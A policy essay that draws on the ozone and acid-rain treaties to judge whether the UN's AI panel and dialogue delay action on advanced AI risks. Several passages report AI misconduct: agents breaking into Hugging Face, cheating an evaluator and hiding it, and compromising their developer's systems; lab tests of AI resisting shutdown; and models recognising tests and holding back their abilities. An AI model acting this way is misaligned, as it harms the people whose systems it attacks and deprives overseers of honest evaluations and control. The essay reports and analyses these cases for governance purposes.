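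Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. Industrialized members had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and halve it by 1998, while developing countries got ten more years. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, so a producer that stayed out would lose customers. A large majority of members could tighten the cuts for everyone without another round of ratification. In 1990 members agreed to phase CFCs out completely and to set up a fund for developing countries, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The amount of ozone-depleting substances in the atmosphere peaked between 1992 and 1994, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2009).

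The Vienna Convention's legal duties cannot have caused the Montreal Protocol, because the convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after governments signed the protocol. The negotiations for the convention probably helped more. When scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, governments already had a deadline, a secretariat and delegates who knew the subject. That may have saved a year or two, but the new evidence, the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and the American interest in a rule all came from outside the convention.

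### Acid rain: from Geneva to Helsinki and Oslo

Acid rain was a harder problem in one respect, because the countries that suffered most could not solve it alone. More than 60 percent of the sulphur that fell on Norway and Sweden came from abroad, according to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*. Roughly half of the sulphur that fell on West Germany also came from other countries.

The Swedish scientist Svante Odén drew attention to acid rain in 1967. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues recount in *Acid rain and air pollution* (2019) that members of an OECD committee thought sulphur was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. They changed their minds after the Swedish delegate reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents. Eleven countries then took part in a joint study, which concluded in 1977 that emissions from other countries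 measurably affected the air in every European country. The researchers drew up "blame matrices" that estimated how much pollution each country sent to each of the others.

Governments on both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on air pollution in Geneva in November 1979. It obliged them to "endeavour to limit" pollution and to reduce it "as far as possible". *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Byrne, 2015) quotes a description of the text as having "no numerical goals, limits, timetables, abatement measures or enforcement provisions". But under the text published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1983), members did have to exchange emissions data, starting with sulphur dioxide, and their representatives had to meet at least once a year. Members also endorsed a shared monitoring programme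 that had begun in 1977.

Britain and West Germany resisted any specific cut in sulphur emissions in 1979, but by 1983 West Germany was campaigning for one. *Reversing Course*, by Sprinz and Wahl, traces the change to domestic events. In November 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a series on dying forests, and the Green Party began to win seats. Official surveys classed 10 percent of the country's forest as moderately to seriously damaged in 1983 and 17 percent a year later. West Germany already had air pollution laws it could tighten, and its first plant for removing sulphur from chimney gases dated from 1971.

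At a meeting under the convention in June 1983, the Nordic countries renewed their call for a 30 percent cut in sulphur, this time with West Germany's support. The following March, a group of countries including Canada and France declared in Ottawa that they would make the cut by 1993. The pledge by this "30% Club" was not legally binding, but Byrne thinks it shamed reluctant governments and strongly influenced the protocol that governments adopted in Helsinki in July 1985. The protocol legally required the same 30 percent cut, measured from 1980 levels. Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and Yugoslavia did not join, and the others went ahead without them. The preamble, available on the treaty database InforMEA, merely recognizes that some states that did not sign would still help to reduce pollution.

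The 1979 convention gave the Nordic governments a regular meeting at which to repeat their proposal, and data that made it harder to deny that pollution crossed borders. It did not change the position of West Germany, which mostly adopted its measures at home before signing the matching protocols. West Germany changed its position because of alarm over forest damage, and that alarm was partly mistaken. Sprinz and Wahl report that researchers attributed the damage to many causes, not to air pollution alone, and Grennfelt and colleagues call the warnings of the time "often exaggerated".

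The convention's institutions contributed more to the next sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. Negotiators based it on critical loads, the amounts of pollution an ecosystem can take without significant harm. Each country mapped its own critical loads, and modellers then worked out where in Europe cuts would do the most good for the money. The resulting targets ranged from 4 percent for Greece to 87 percent for Germany, according to Patt in *Transboundary Air Pollution*. Governments could hardly have negotiated such a deal without years of shared measurement. But they agreed to close only 60 percent of the gap between their emissions and the critical loads, citing the expense.

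### What the successful cases had in common

The weak agreements on ozone and sulphur are well known because treaties followed. Governments also began with weak texts on forests and climate change, but they have never agreed a treaty on forests, and binding climate limits did not enter into force until 2005. Since weak agreements have had such different results, something other than a weak start must explain why some become binding.

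The clearest difference is that in both successful cases, a large producer of the pollution came to want strict limits that it had opposed or been indifferent to. (In the ozone case, the United States had already wanted some controls, but only on sprays.) The United States and West Germany both expected to benefit from their own cuts and wanted foreign competitors to bear similar costs. Mitchell and colleagues say that agreement is easier when states both cause a problem and suffer from it than when upstream polluters harm downstream victims. West Germany had thought of itself as an upstream polluter until its forests seemed to be dying.

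Mitchell and colleagues also think that states agree more easily when there are fewer of them and when others can readily observe their behaviour. Having few producers cannot be essential, since states agreed to cut sulphur even though it came from power stations and factories all over Europe. Being able to measure pollution seems more important, because both the blame matrices and a percentage cut depended on it.

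| Condition | CFCs, 1987 | Sulphur, 1985 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes: a small number of chemical companies | No | Yes, for now |
| Substitutes | In development, at a higher price | Available: cleaner fuel and filters | Depends on the rule |
| Measurable compliance | Yes: production and trade figures | Yes: estimates from fuel burned | Partly |
| A large producer gains from a rule | Yes: the United States | Yes: West Germany | Not so far |
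| Willing states can achieve much alone | Yes, with trade restrictions | Yes: each cut helped the neighbours | No, unless they include the United States or China |

### Whether advanced AI meets these conditions

Few companies produce advanced AI, perhaps fewer than produced CFCs. A rule on training the largest models would currently apply to a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese. But this concentration may not last as long as it did for CFCs, because someone who obtains a copy of a model can run it without building the equivalent of a chemical plant.

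People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold. Similarly, governments that want AI to help discover medicines would be just as satisfied with a safer system that did so. But governments also want to stay ahead of their rivals, and a safer but less capable model would not help them do that. A rule requiring tests before release would be easier to accept, since companies could keep any model that passed. Companies would then need reliable tests and methods of control, which, according to the Scientific Panel, lag behind what the models can do. DuPont had little reason to produce substitutes until it expected a rule, which suggests that governments should not simply wait for those methods to appear.

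Compliance with an AI agreement would be only partly measurable, because inspectors could count chips but could not easily check what the chips were computing without seeing secrets. A limit on the number of chips would therefore be the closest equivalent to the sulphur protocol's percentage cut. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be much harder to check.

AI most clearly lacks a leading producer that wants a rule. Like the United States in the 1980s, the European Union has rules at home that it would like others to share, but it does not lead the industry. The American government rejects international rules on AI. West Germany's change of policy shows that a powerful opponent can change its position within a few years once it believes it is being harmed itself. So far AI has not had that effect. Even after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the American representative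 warned the Security Council against global governance.

Willing states could not achieve much alone on AI either. Norway got cleaner rain from every neighbour that joined the sulphur protocol, whether or not Britain did. By contrast, if the 20 or so governments that signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration on frontier AI bound themselves to it, most would have no frontier developer to restrain. Like the Ottawa declaration, theirs is a public promise by a group that wants to go further than the rest. But the Ottawa countries promised to cut their own pollution, and they included one of Western Europe's biggest polluters. To have a similar influence, the AI signatories would probably have to use their markets, for instance by refusing to buy models that had not passed a test.

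The two conventions also differed from the UN's AI bodies in legal form. Though shallow, they were treaties whose members met regularly and could develop stronger rules. The Global Dialogue has no power to adopt anything. The history of ozone and sulphur therefore supports a framework convention, such as the one Singapore has proposed, better than it supports a yearly discussion. The Dialogue might still lead to such a convention.

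### How much the sulphur protocols achieved

A binding rule is worth working towards only if it changes what governments do. Grennfelt and colleagues report that European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80 percent from their peak, but that Eastern Europe made substantial cuts only after its industry collapsed around 1990. Byrne cites scholars who think countries met the 1985 target mainly because heavy industry declined and energy policy changed for other reasons.

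In *The effect of international environmental institutions*, Bernauer describes the general form of this objection. Sceptics argue that governments sign treaties that suit their interests and then act on those interests, so any link between the treaty and their behaviour is spurious. To answer them, a researcher has to estimate what the same governments would have done without the treaty.

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, compared each protocol member with a weighted mix of non-members whose emissions had previously followed a similar path. With 1980 as the starting year, members of the Helsinki protocol emitted 23 percent less sulphur dioxide than the comparison group after five years. When Isaksen instead started from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. Most earlier studies had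 found no effect.

Isaksen prefers the earlier date because the protocol measured cuts from 1980, and governments may have started early, expecting a limit. But this approach credits the protocol with cuts that governments made before they signed it. Defenders of weak processes could credit the 1979 convention instead. Another possibility, which Isaksen acknowledges, is that the countries most willing to join were those whose emissions were already falling.

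Governments have made both binding and voluntary promises to limit nitrogen oxide emissions, which allows a rough comparison. In 1988 they adopted a protocol that required members to hold these emissions at their 1987 level, and 12 of them also declared that they would cut theirs by 30 percent. Byrne reports that only three of the 12 had kept the voluntary promise by 1998. Isaksen estimates that members of the binding protocol emitted 18 percent less after ten years than they would have without it. The protocol seems to have achieved more than the declaration, but this does not prove that legal form made the difference, because the voluntary promise was much more ambitious.

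### Hoffman and colleagues on the effects of treaties

In 2022 a team led by the lawyer Steven Hoffman published "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", a synthesis of research on treaties, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. They covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security.

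Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields, the team found no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some treaties may have done harm. For example, studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

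The team also compared four features that treaties use to hold members to account. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement through consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated through economic organizations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories. If so, talks among the few governments with frontier AI companies would be more promising than talks among all 193 UN members.

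The synthesis is good evidence against assuming that a treaty will work because it is binding. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan the researchers published in advance, listed comparisons by field, enforcement and number of countries, so they probably didn't choose these comparisons because the results were striking.

It is weaker evidence that any particular treaty failed. The team converted the results to z-statistics, which divide an estimate by its standard error. Suppose two studies both find that a treaty cut pollution by 10 percent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points in one and 2.5 in the other. Their z-statistics are 1 and 4, although both found the same cut. Z-statistics help show whether studies of very different things found effects in the same direction, but they do not show how much a treaty achieved. An average for a whole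 field can also hide a few successes among many failures.

Results also depend on method, as research on both sulphur and the children's convention shows. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites an earlier study that found weak statistical evidence of a benefit for measles vaccination and no significant effect on another vaccine. A treaty that nearly every country joins is especially hard to evaluate because few countries are left for comparison. This is true of the Montreal Protocol, probably the most successful environmental treaty.

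Enforcement may also contribute less to treaties' success than it appears to. Governments probably accept sanctions more readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with sanctions might have outperformed other treaties even without them. According to Poirier, trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because each member gains directly from access to the others' markets.

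Hoffman's team found larger effects when studies measured from the signing of a treaty than from ratification, and no effect when they measured from entry into force. Poirier suggests that the attention and contact involved in negotiating may matter more than the resulting law. If so, that would strengthen the case for the Global Dialogue, which offers contact but creates no law. But Isaksen's results on sulphur followed the same pattern, and in that case governments may have acted early because they expected a binding limit. A dialogue that nobody expects to lead to a limit would not have that effect.

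Bernauer and colleagues found no clear evidence that enforcement clauses deter countries from joining environmental treaties. If enforcement does help, negotiators may therefore be giving it up too readily. But a government with a leading AI industry would have more to fear from real sanctions than most members of an environmental treaty do.

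## Whether the UN talks cost time on advanced AI risks

Governments took two years to get from the Vienna Convention to limits on CFCs, and six to get from the 1979 air pollution convention to limits on sulphur. Some forecasts suggest they have less time to deal with advanced AI risks.

A weak UN process could delay action on advanced AI risks in three ways. Governments might wait for it to report before acting. It might occupy diplomats and scientists who could have done more elsewhere. Or it might persuade the public that somebody is dealing with the danger, which would take pressure off governments. Evidence that the UN is slow does not establish any of these, because the process delays action only if somebody would have acted faster without it.

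### The UN calendar and the forecasts

The Scientific Panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened. The report was preliminary, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The second Dialogue is scheduled for May 2027, and the review that may decide the future of the Panel and the Dialogue falls between September 2027 and September 2028.

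The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a doubling every four to seven months in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. The table shows how much longer those tasks would be by those dates at that rate.

| Date | UN event | Length of tasks, compared with July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | First report and first Dialogue | 1 |
| May 2027 | Second Dialogue | 3 to 6 times |
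| September 2027 | Earliest start of the review | 4 to 11 times |
| September 2028 | Latest end of the review | 13 to 90 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete is only one measure of progress. Even at the slower rate, agents would be able to do far more by the time governments review the two bodies than when the Assembly created them.

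The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the biggest changes to come before the review is over. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecast has also changed a lot. Before this update, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

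Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to affect society more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI's effects arrive more than its capabilities will. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They recommend institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

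If the AI Futures Project is right, governments will review the UN's AI bodies after the time when rules on AI research would have mattered most. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a review in 2028 is not obviously too late, and the Dialogue's interest in skills and institutions could be useful preparation.

### The evidence dilemma

The Panel thinks policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The Panel took this idea from the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment by independent scientists.

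Evidence on advanced AI risks lags behind the technology for several reasons. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose much of what governments see. Models may have memorized the answers to public tests, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of them. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may not show their full abilities. Agents are even harder to test because they use tools over long periods and may interact with other agents.

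The earlier example of a $3 billion restriction and a possible $10 billion harm left out the chance that the harm would come before the study finished. If the chance of danger is two in five, restricting the technology at once still costs $3 billion, while waiting for a study that is sure to finish in time costs $1.2 billion on average.

Waiting costs more if the accident might come first. With an even chance of that, the average cost of waiting rises to $2.6 billion, which is still less than the cost of restricting the technology at once. Waiting becomes the worse choice when the chance passes about 64 percent, or about 5 percent if the accident would cost $100 billion. A government that fears a very large accident should therefore be much less willing to wait, even if it thinks the accident will probably not happen soon.

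The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests harder tests in which models carry out tasks, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including reports of accidents. It also says that most of the governance instruments governments need already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. That gives governments little reason to wait for the Panel's next report.

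### What the Panel's first report covers

The Panel's first report is as broad as its mandate and has eight main findings. The table shows how much each one addresses advanced AI risks, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty weapons.

| Finding | Advanced AI risks |
|---|---|
| Capabilities are advancing faster than measurement and governance | Partly: deception, and models that recognize tests |
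| Only a handful of actors have trained frontier models | Briefly: misuse of open models |
| Inputs and outcomes are uneven between countries and languages | No |
| The AI divide is about influence as well as access | Briefly: open models with dangerous abilities |
| AI needs a supportive environment to be useful | No |
| AI agents are a step change for governance | Mainly |
| AI can erode a shared sense of reality | No |
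| AI is transforming human rights, including children's rights | No |

The rest of the report has a similar balance. Of its seven chapters on particular domains, only the one on security and the environment mentions loss of control in its main takeaway. Others cover subjects such as farming, jobs, elections and companion chatbots.

The Panel writes more strongly about control than a count of its headings suggests. It says that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and it reports laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These warnings are in the summary, so a minister who read nothing else would still see them.

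The Panel says much less about weapons. It lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technology by private groups among its evidence gaps. It says studies show that AI is lowering the expertise such groups need, but that nobody understands the extent of the risk well. It regards military aspects of the subject as outside its mandate because the Assembly limited both bodies to civilian AI.

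The topics the Panel named for later briefs were also broad: the environment, child safety, how well governance instruments work, and perhaps space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. But it left itself free to choose others, and its first brief was on none of the topics it named.

### What participants agreed on in Geneva

The July Dialogue had more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three scholars on EJIL: Talk!, an international law blog. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September.

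*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's office for digital technology (ODET), lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit. The third is the need to protect human rights, and children in particular. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of these is specifically about advanced AI risks.

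The co-chairs were listing agreements, so participants may well have discussed those risks without agreeing on them. But an EJIL: Talk! analysis of the statements themselves found very little about which forum should prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to AI technology, which the analysis suggests could produce some commitments.

Even on human rights, the statements seem to show less agreement than the summary does. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but the statements by the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. The co-chairs applied a generous standard when they called this convergence, and they still did not find convergence on advanced AI risks.

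The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder for governments to agree on anything of substance. The next co-chairs have about eight months between the summary and the second Dialogue to turn broad themes into something more specific.

### The brief on AI agents

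The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in came out on 21 September 2026, much sooner than its yearly schedule required. The UN panels on fallout and climate each took about two years to produce their first reports.

According to the summary in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, besides breaking into Hugging Face, the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel treats this as a real-world warning of misalignment, in which a capable AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended.

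Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said researchers had long expected three conditions to lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) adds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents.

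The Panel released an unedited version so that leaders would have it during the General Assembly's opening week, and Bengio attended the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI two days later. This is good evidence that the Panel's breadth need not slow it down or keep it from addressing the most serious risks.

But the brief also shows how governments limited the Panel. The Panel cannot demand information, so it had to rely on disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but made no recommendations. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognize every pattern. This is a strong argument for incident sharing, which the Assembly left out of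 the Dialogue's mandate.

Some critics think the brief misdirects governments. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They object to reading the agents' written reasoning as evidence of human-like motives. In their view, governments can already hold companies liable for such conduct, and talk of losing control makes an ordinary corporate failure look like a technical mystery. If they are right, the brief could itself cause delay, because regulators might wait for a technical solution instead of enforcing existing law.

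The Panel's position is closer to theirs than this suggests. According to the press release, the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The brief also discusses liability, but says it is hard to establish what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to cover. A company can be at fault for training a system that pursues the wrong goals, so a regulator could accept both explanations.

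### Whether governments are waiting for the Panel

The clearest evidence that governments are waiting for the UN would be a government postponing a measure it had ready and citing the Panel's next report as the reason. A weaker sign would be officials responding to calls for rules by saying that the UN is studying the subject, as governments could do about nuclear fallout in the 1950s.

There is no clear case of either on AI so far. When the Panel's first report came out, Secretary-General Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Taking part in the UN process evidently did not stop Finland from pressing for more. Its delegation praised the Dialogue as an inclusive forum, and two months later Finland and Norway launched their call for testing frontier models, on the same day that the Panel published its brief.

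The lack of examples is limited evidence, because the American government openly rejects global governance of AI and so does not need the Panel as an excuse. Other governments may still find one useful, especially since they could say they are waiting for the comprehensive report due in 2027. They could also cite the brief on agents, which says that no reliable estimate exists of how likely the worst outcomes are. An American delegate made similar use of scientific uncertainty in the 1958 debate on nuclear tests.

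The UN timetable itself causes some delay. Resolution 79/325 leaves common understandings on AI governance until after the second Dialogue, so governments that want the Assembly to negotiate something sooner have to act outside the process they agreed to.

### The Carnegie proposal for two tracks

If the UN talks drew attention away from advanced AI risks, a better effort would have lost people, money or momentum when the talks began. Knowing what the alternative to the Panel was helps in judging whether this happened.

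In August 2024, before the Assembly had agreed to create a panel, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued that no single institution could do the whole job of assessing AI's risks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper drew on an expert workshop held that July. Including many governments wins political support but slows the work. Covering many topics attracts more countries but makes a report less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but excludes the newest information, much of which companies hold.

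They therefore recommended two assessments. The UN would run a broad one covering many risks and benefits, on a cycle of several years. Governments would be closely involved, as in the IPCC. A separate body, led mainly by independent scientists, would publish a yearly assessment of advanced AI risks. The two could share advisers and staff, but close ties might slow the scientists down.

They considered three hosts for the second assessment and found that the network of national AI safety institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD was too exclusive, and the International Science Council had less secure funding. The UN could take on both assessments, but they thought this would endanger the speed, focus and independence of the one on advanced AI.

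The Assembly combined the two tracks. The Panel has the broad scope that Pouget and colleagues wanted for the UN, but scientists control its reports, as in their other track. They had warned against this combination because it might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The first report partly supports the worry about dilution. The brief on agents is evidence against it, though the Panel probably could not have published the brief so quickly if governments had had to approve the text.

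The second track also exists. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in reviewing the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit had asked for this series of reports. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

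| | Scope | Who controls the text | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie proposal, UN track | Many risks and benefits | Scientists and governments | Every several years |
| Carnegie proposal, separate track | Advanced AI risks | Mainly independent scientists | Yearly |
| Scientific Panel | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Independent scientists | Yearly, plus briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | General-purpose AI: capabilities, risks and safety | Independent scientists | About yearly so far |

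The UN Panel has evidently not displaced the narrower assessment. The assessment's 2026 edition came out in February, the same month the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, and the Panel then drew on it for its own report. A government that wants a scientific review of advanced AI risks can still use that assessment, without going through the Panel's chapters on farming and schools.

The strain is more likely to fall on individuals such as Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. If the next edition of the report came out late or much thinner, that would be some evidence that the UN was drawing effort away from it. Sharing a chair also brings technical knowledge into a body that has few formal ways of getting it. Pouget and colleagues suggested a similar benefit when they proposed sharing advisers.

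Diplomats also have limited time. If 4,200 people each spent two days at the Dialogue, that would total about 38 years of one person's work, not counting months of consultations beforehand. Some would have been in Geneva anyway for the conference held alongside it, and few had the authority to negotiate limits on frontier AI. The burden may be heavier for a small foreign ministry where one or two officials follow every AI meeting, but such a ministry was unlikely to be leading talks on advanced AI risks.

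### Direct talks between the United States and China

The most important alternative to the UN is an understanding between the two leading AI powers. They have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so rules that both accepted would cover most of the computing that advanced AI needs, even if no other government joined.

The United States and China have begun discussing AI without waiting for the UN. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave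 no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

They also discussed military AI, which the Assembly excluded from the scope of the Panel and the Dialogue. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

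The UN process is therefore probably not delaying the most important talks. Abolishing the Dialogue would not make the White House more willing to accept limits at the UN, and its two days of meetings a year do not prevent American and Chinese officials from meeting separately.

The bilateral talks between Washington and Beijing are not yet a strong alternative to the UN process. They have produced less published text than the UN has, and the two leaders can abandon an unwritten understanding at any time. Other countries have no part in the talks, although a serious accident could harm them too. The UN process could still cause delay if other governments relied on it instead of pressing Washington and Beijing for a written agreement, but there is little evidence either way.

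### Whether the public feels reassured

The available evidence on whether the UN process falsely reassures people is indirect, because Lundgren and Tallberg's survey did not test this. To test it directly, researchers could tell half of a survey's respondents about the Panel and the Dialogue, then ask everyone how worried they are and whether they want binding rules. If the respondents who were told about the Panel and the Dialogue wanted binding rules less, that would be direct evidence.

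Press coverage of the Panel would more likely alarm readers than reassure them. Reuters ran its story under the headline *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) presented the same report as a warning that the chance to govern AI may not last. The Panel said in a September press release that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling".

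The Dialogue could reassure people more easily. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that it closed with appeals for cooperation, inclusion and human rights. The article did not mention loss of control. Someone who read only that article might think governments had begun to build a system for governing AI, when they had held a meeting and would meet again in ten months.

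Most people have probably heard of neither body, so the process probably has little effect on public opinion. False reassurance among officials could matter more. A busy minister who knows that the UN has an AI panel may assume that the UN is dealing with advanced AI risks, without knowing that the panel cannot inspect a laboratory or recommend a policy. A survey of officials might reveal such assumptions, but public statements and news coverage would not.

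### Why many governments want the broad agenda

Many UN members see access to AI and protection from its present harms as the reason to have a UN process at all. Critics who say the UN spends too much time on development and rights assume that its main job on AI is to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

The Panel's report gives examples of why. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". In 11 countries of the global South, images of an estimated 1.2 million children have been turned into sexualized deepfakes. AI can also do a lot of good where health services are ready for it. In India, it has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and an existing care network could treat those who needed it.

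A health minister in Addis Ababa can act on findings like these, but can do little about how a company in California trains its agents. It would be odd to call the minister's priorities a distraction, particularly since Pouget and colleagues expected a report limited to advanced AI risks to frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. They counted France and China among those countries, along with poor ones, and thought the findings might not lead to global action without their support. Ireland's representative had already complained that the interim International AI Safety Report was too negative in tone.

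The two agendas also overlap. The Panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or participate meaningfully in governing them. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so safeguards that work in English may fail elsewhere. A government needs trained people before it can understand a safety test, report an AI accident properly or judge whether a proposed treaty is in its interest.

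However, training officials takes years, and the money for it need not fund any work on advanced AI risks. A programme that taught civil servants to use chatbots would count as capacity-building but would not help them judge whether a model was safe to release. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, even a well-designed programme that began after the second Dialogue would prepare few governments in time.
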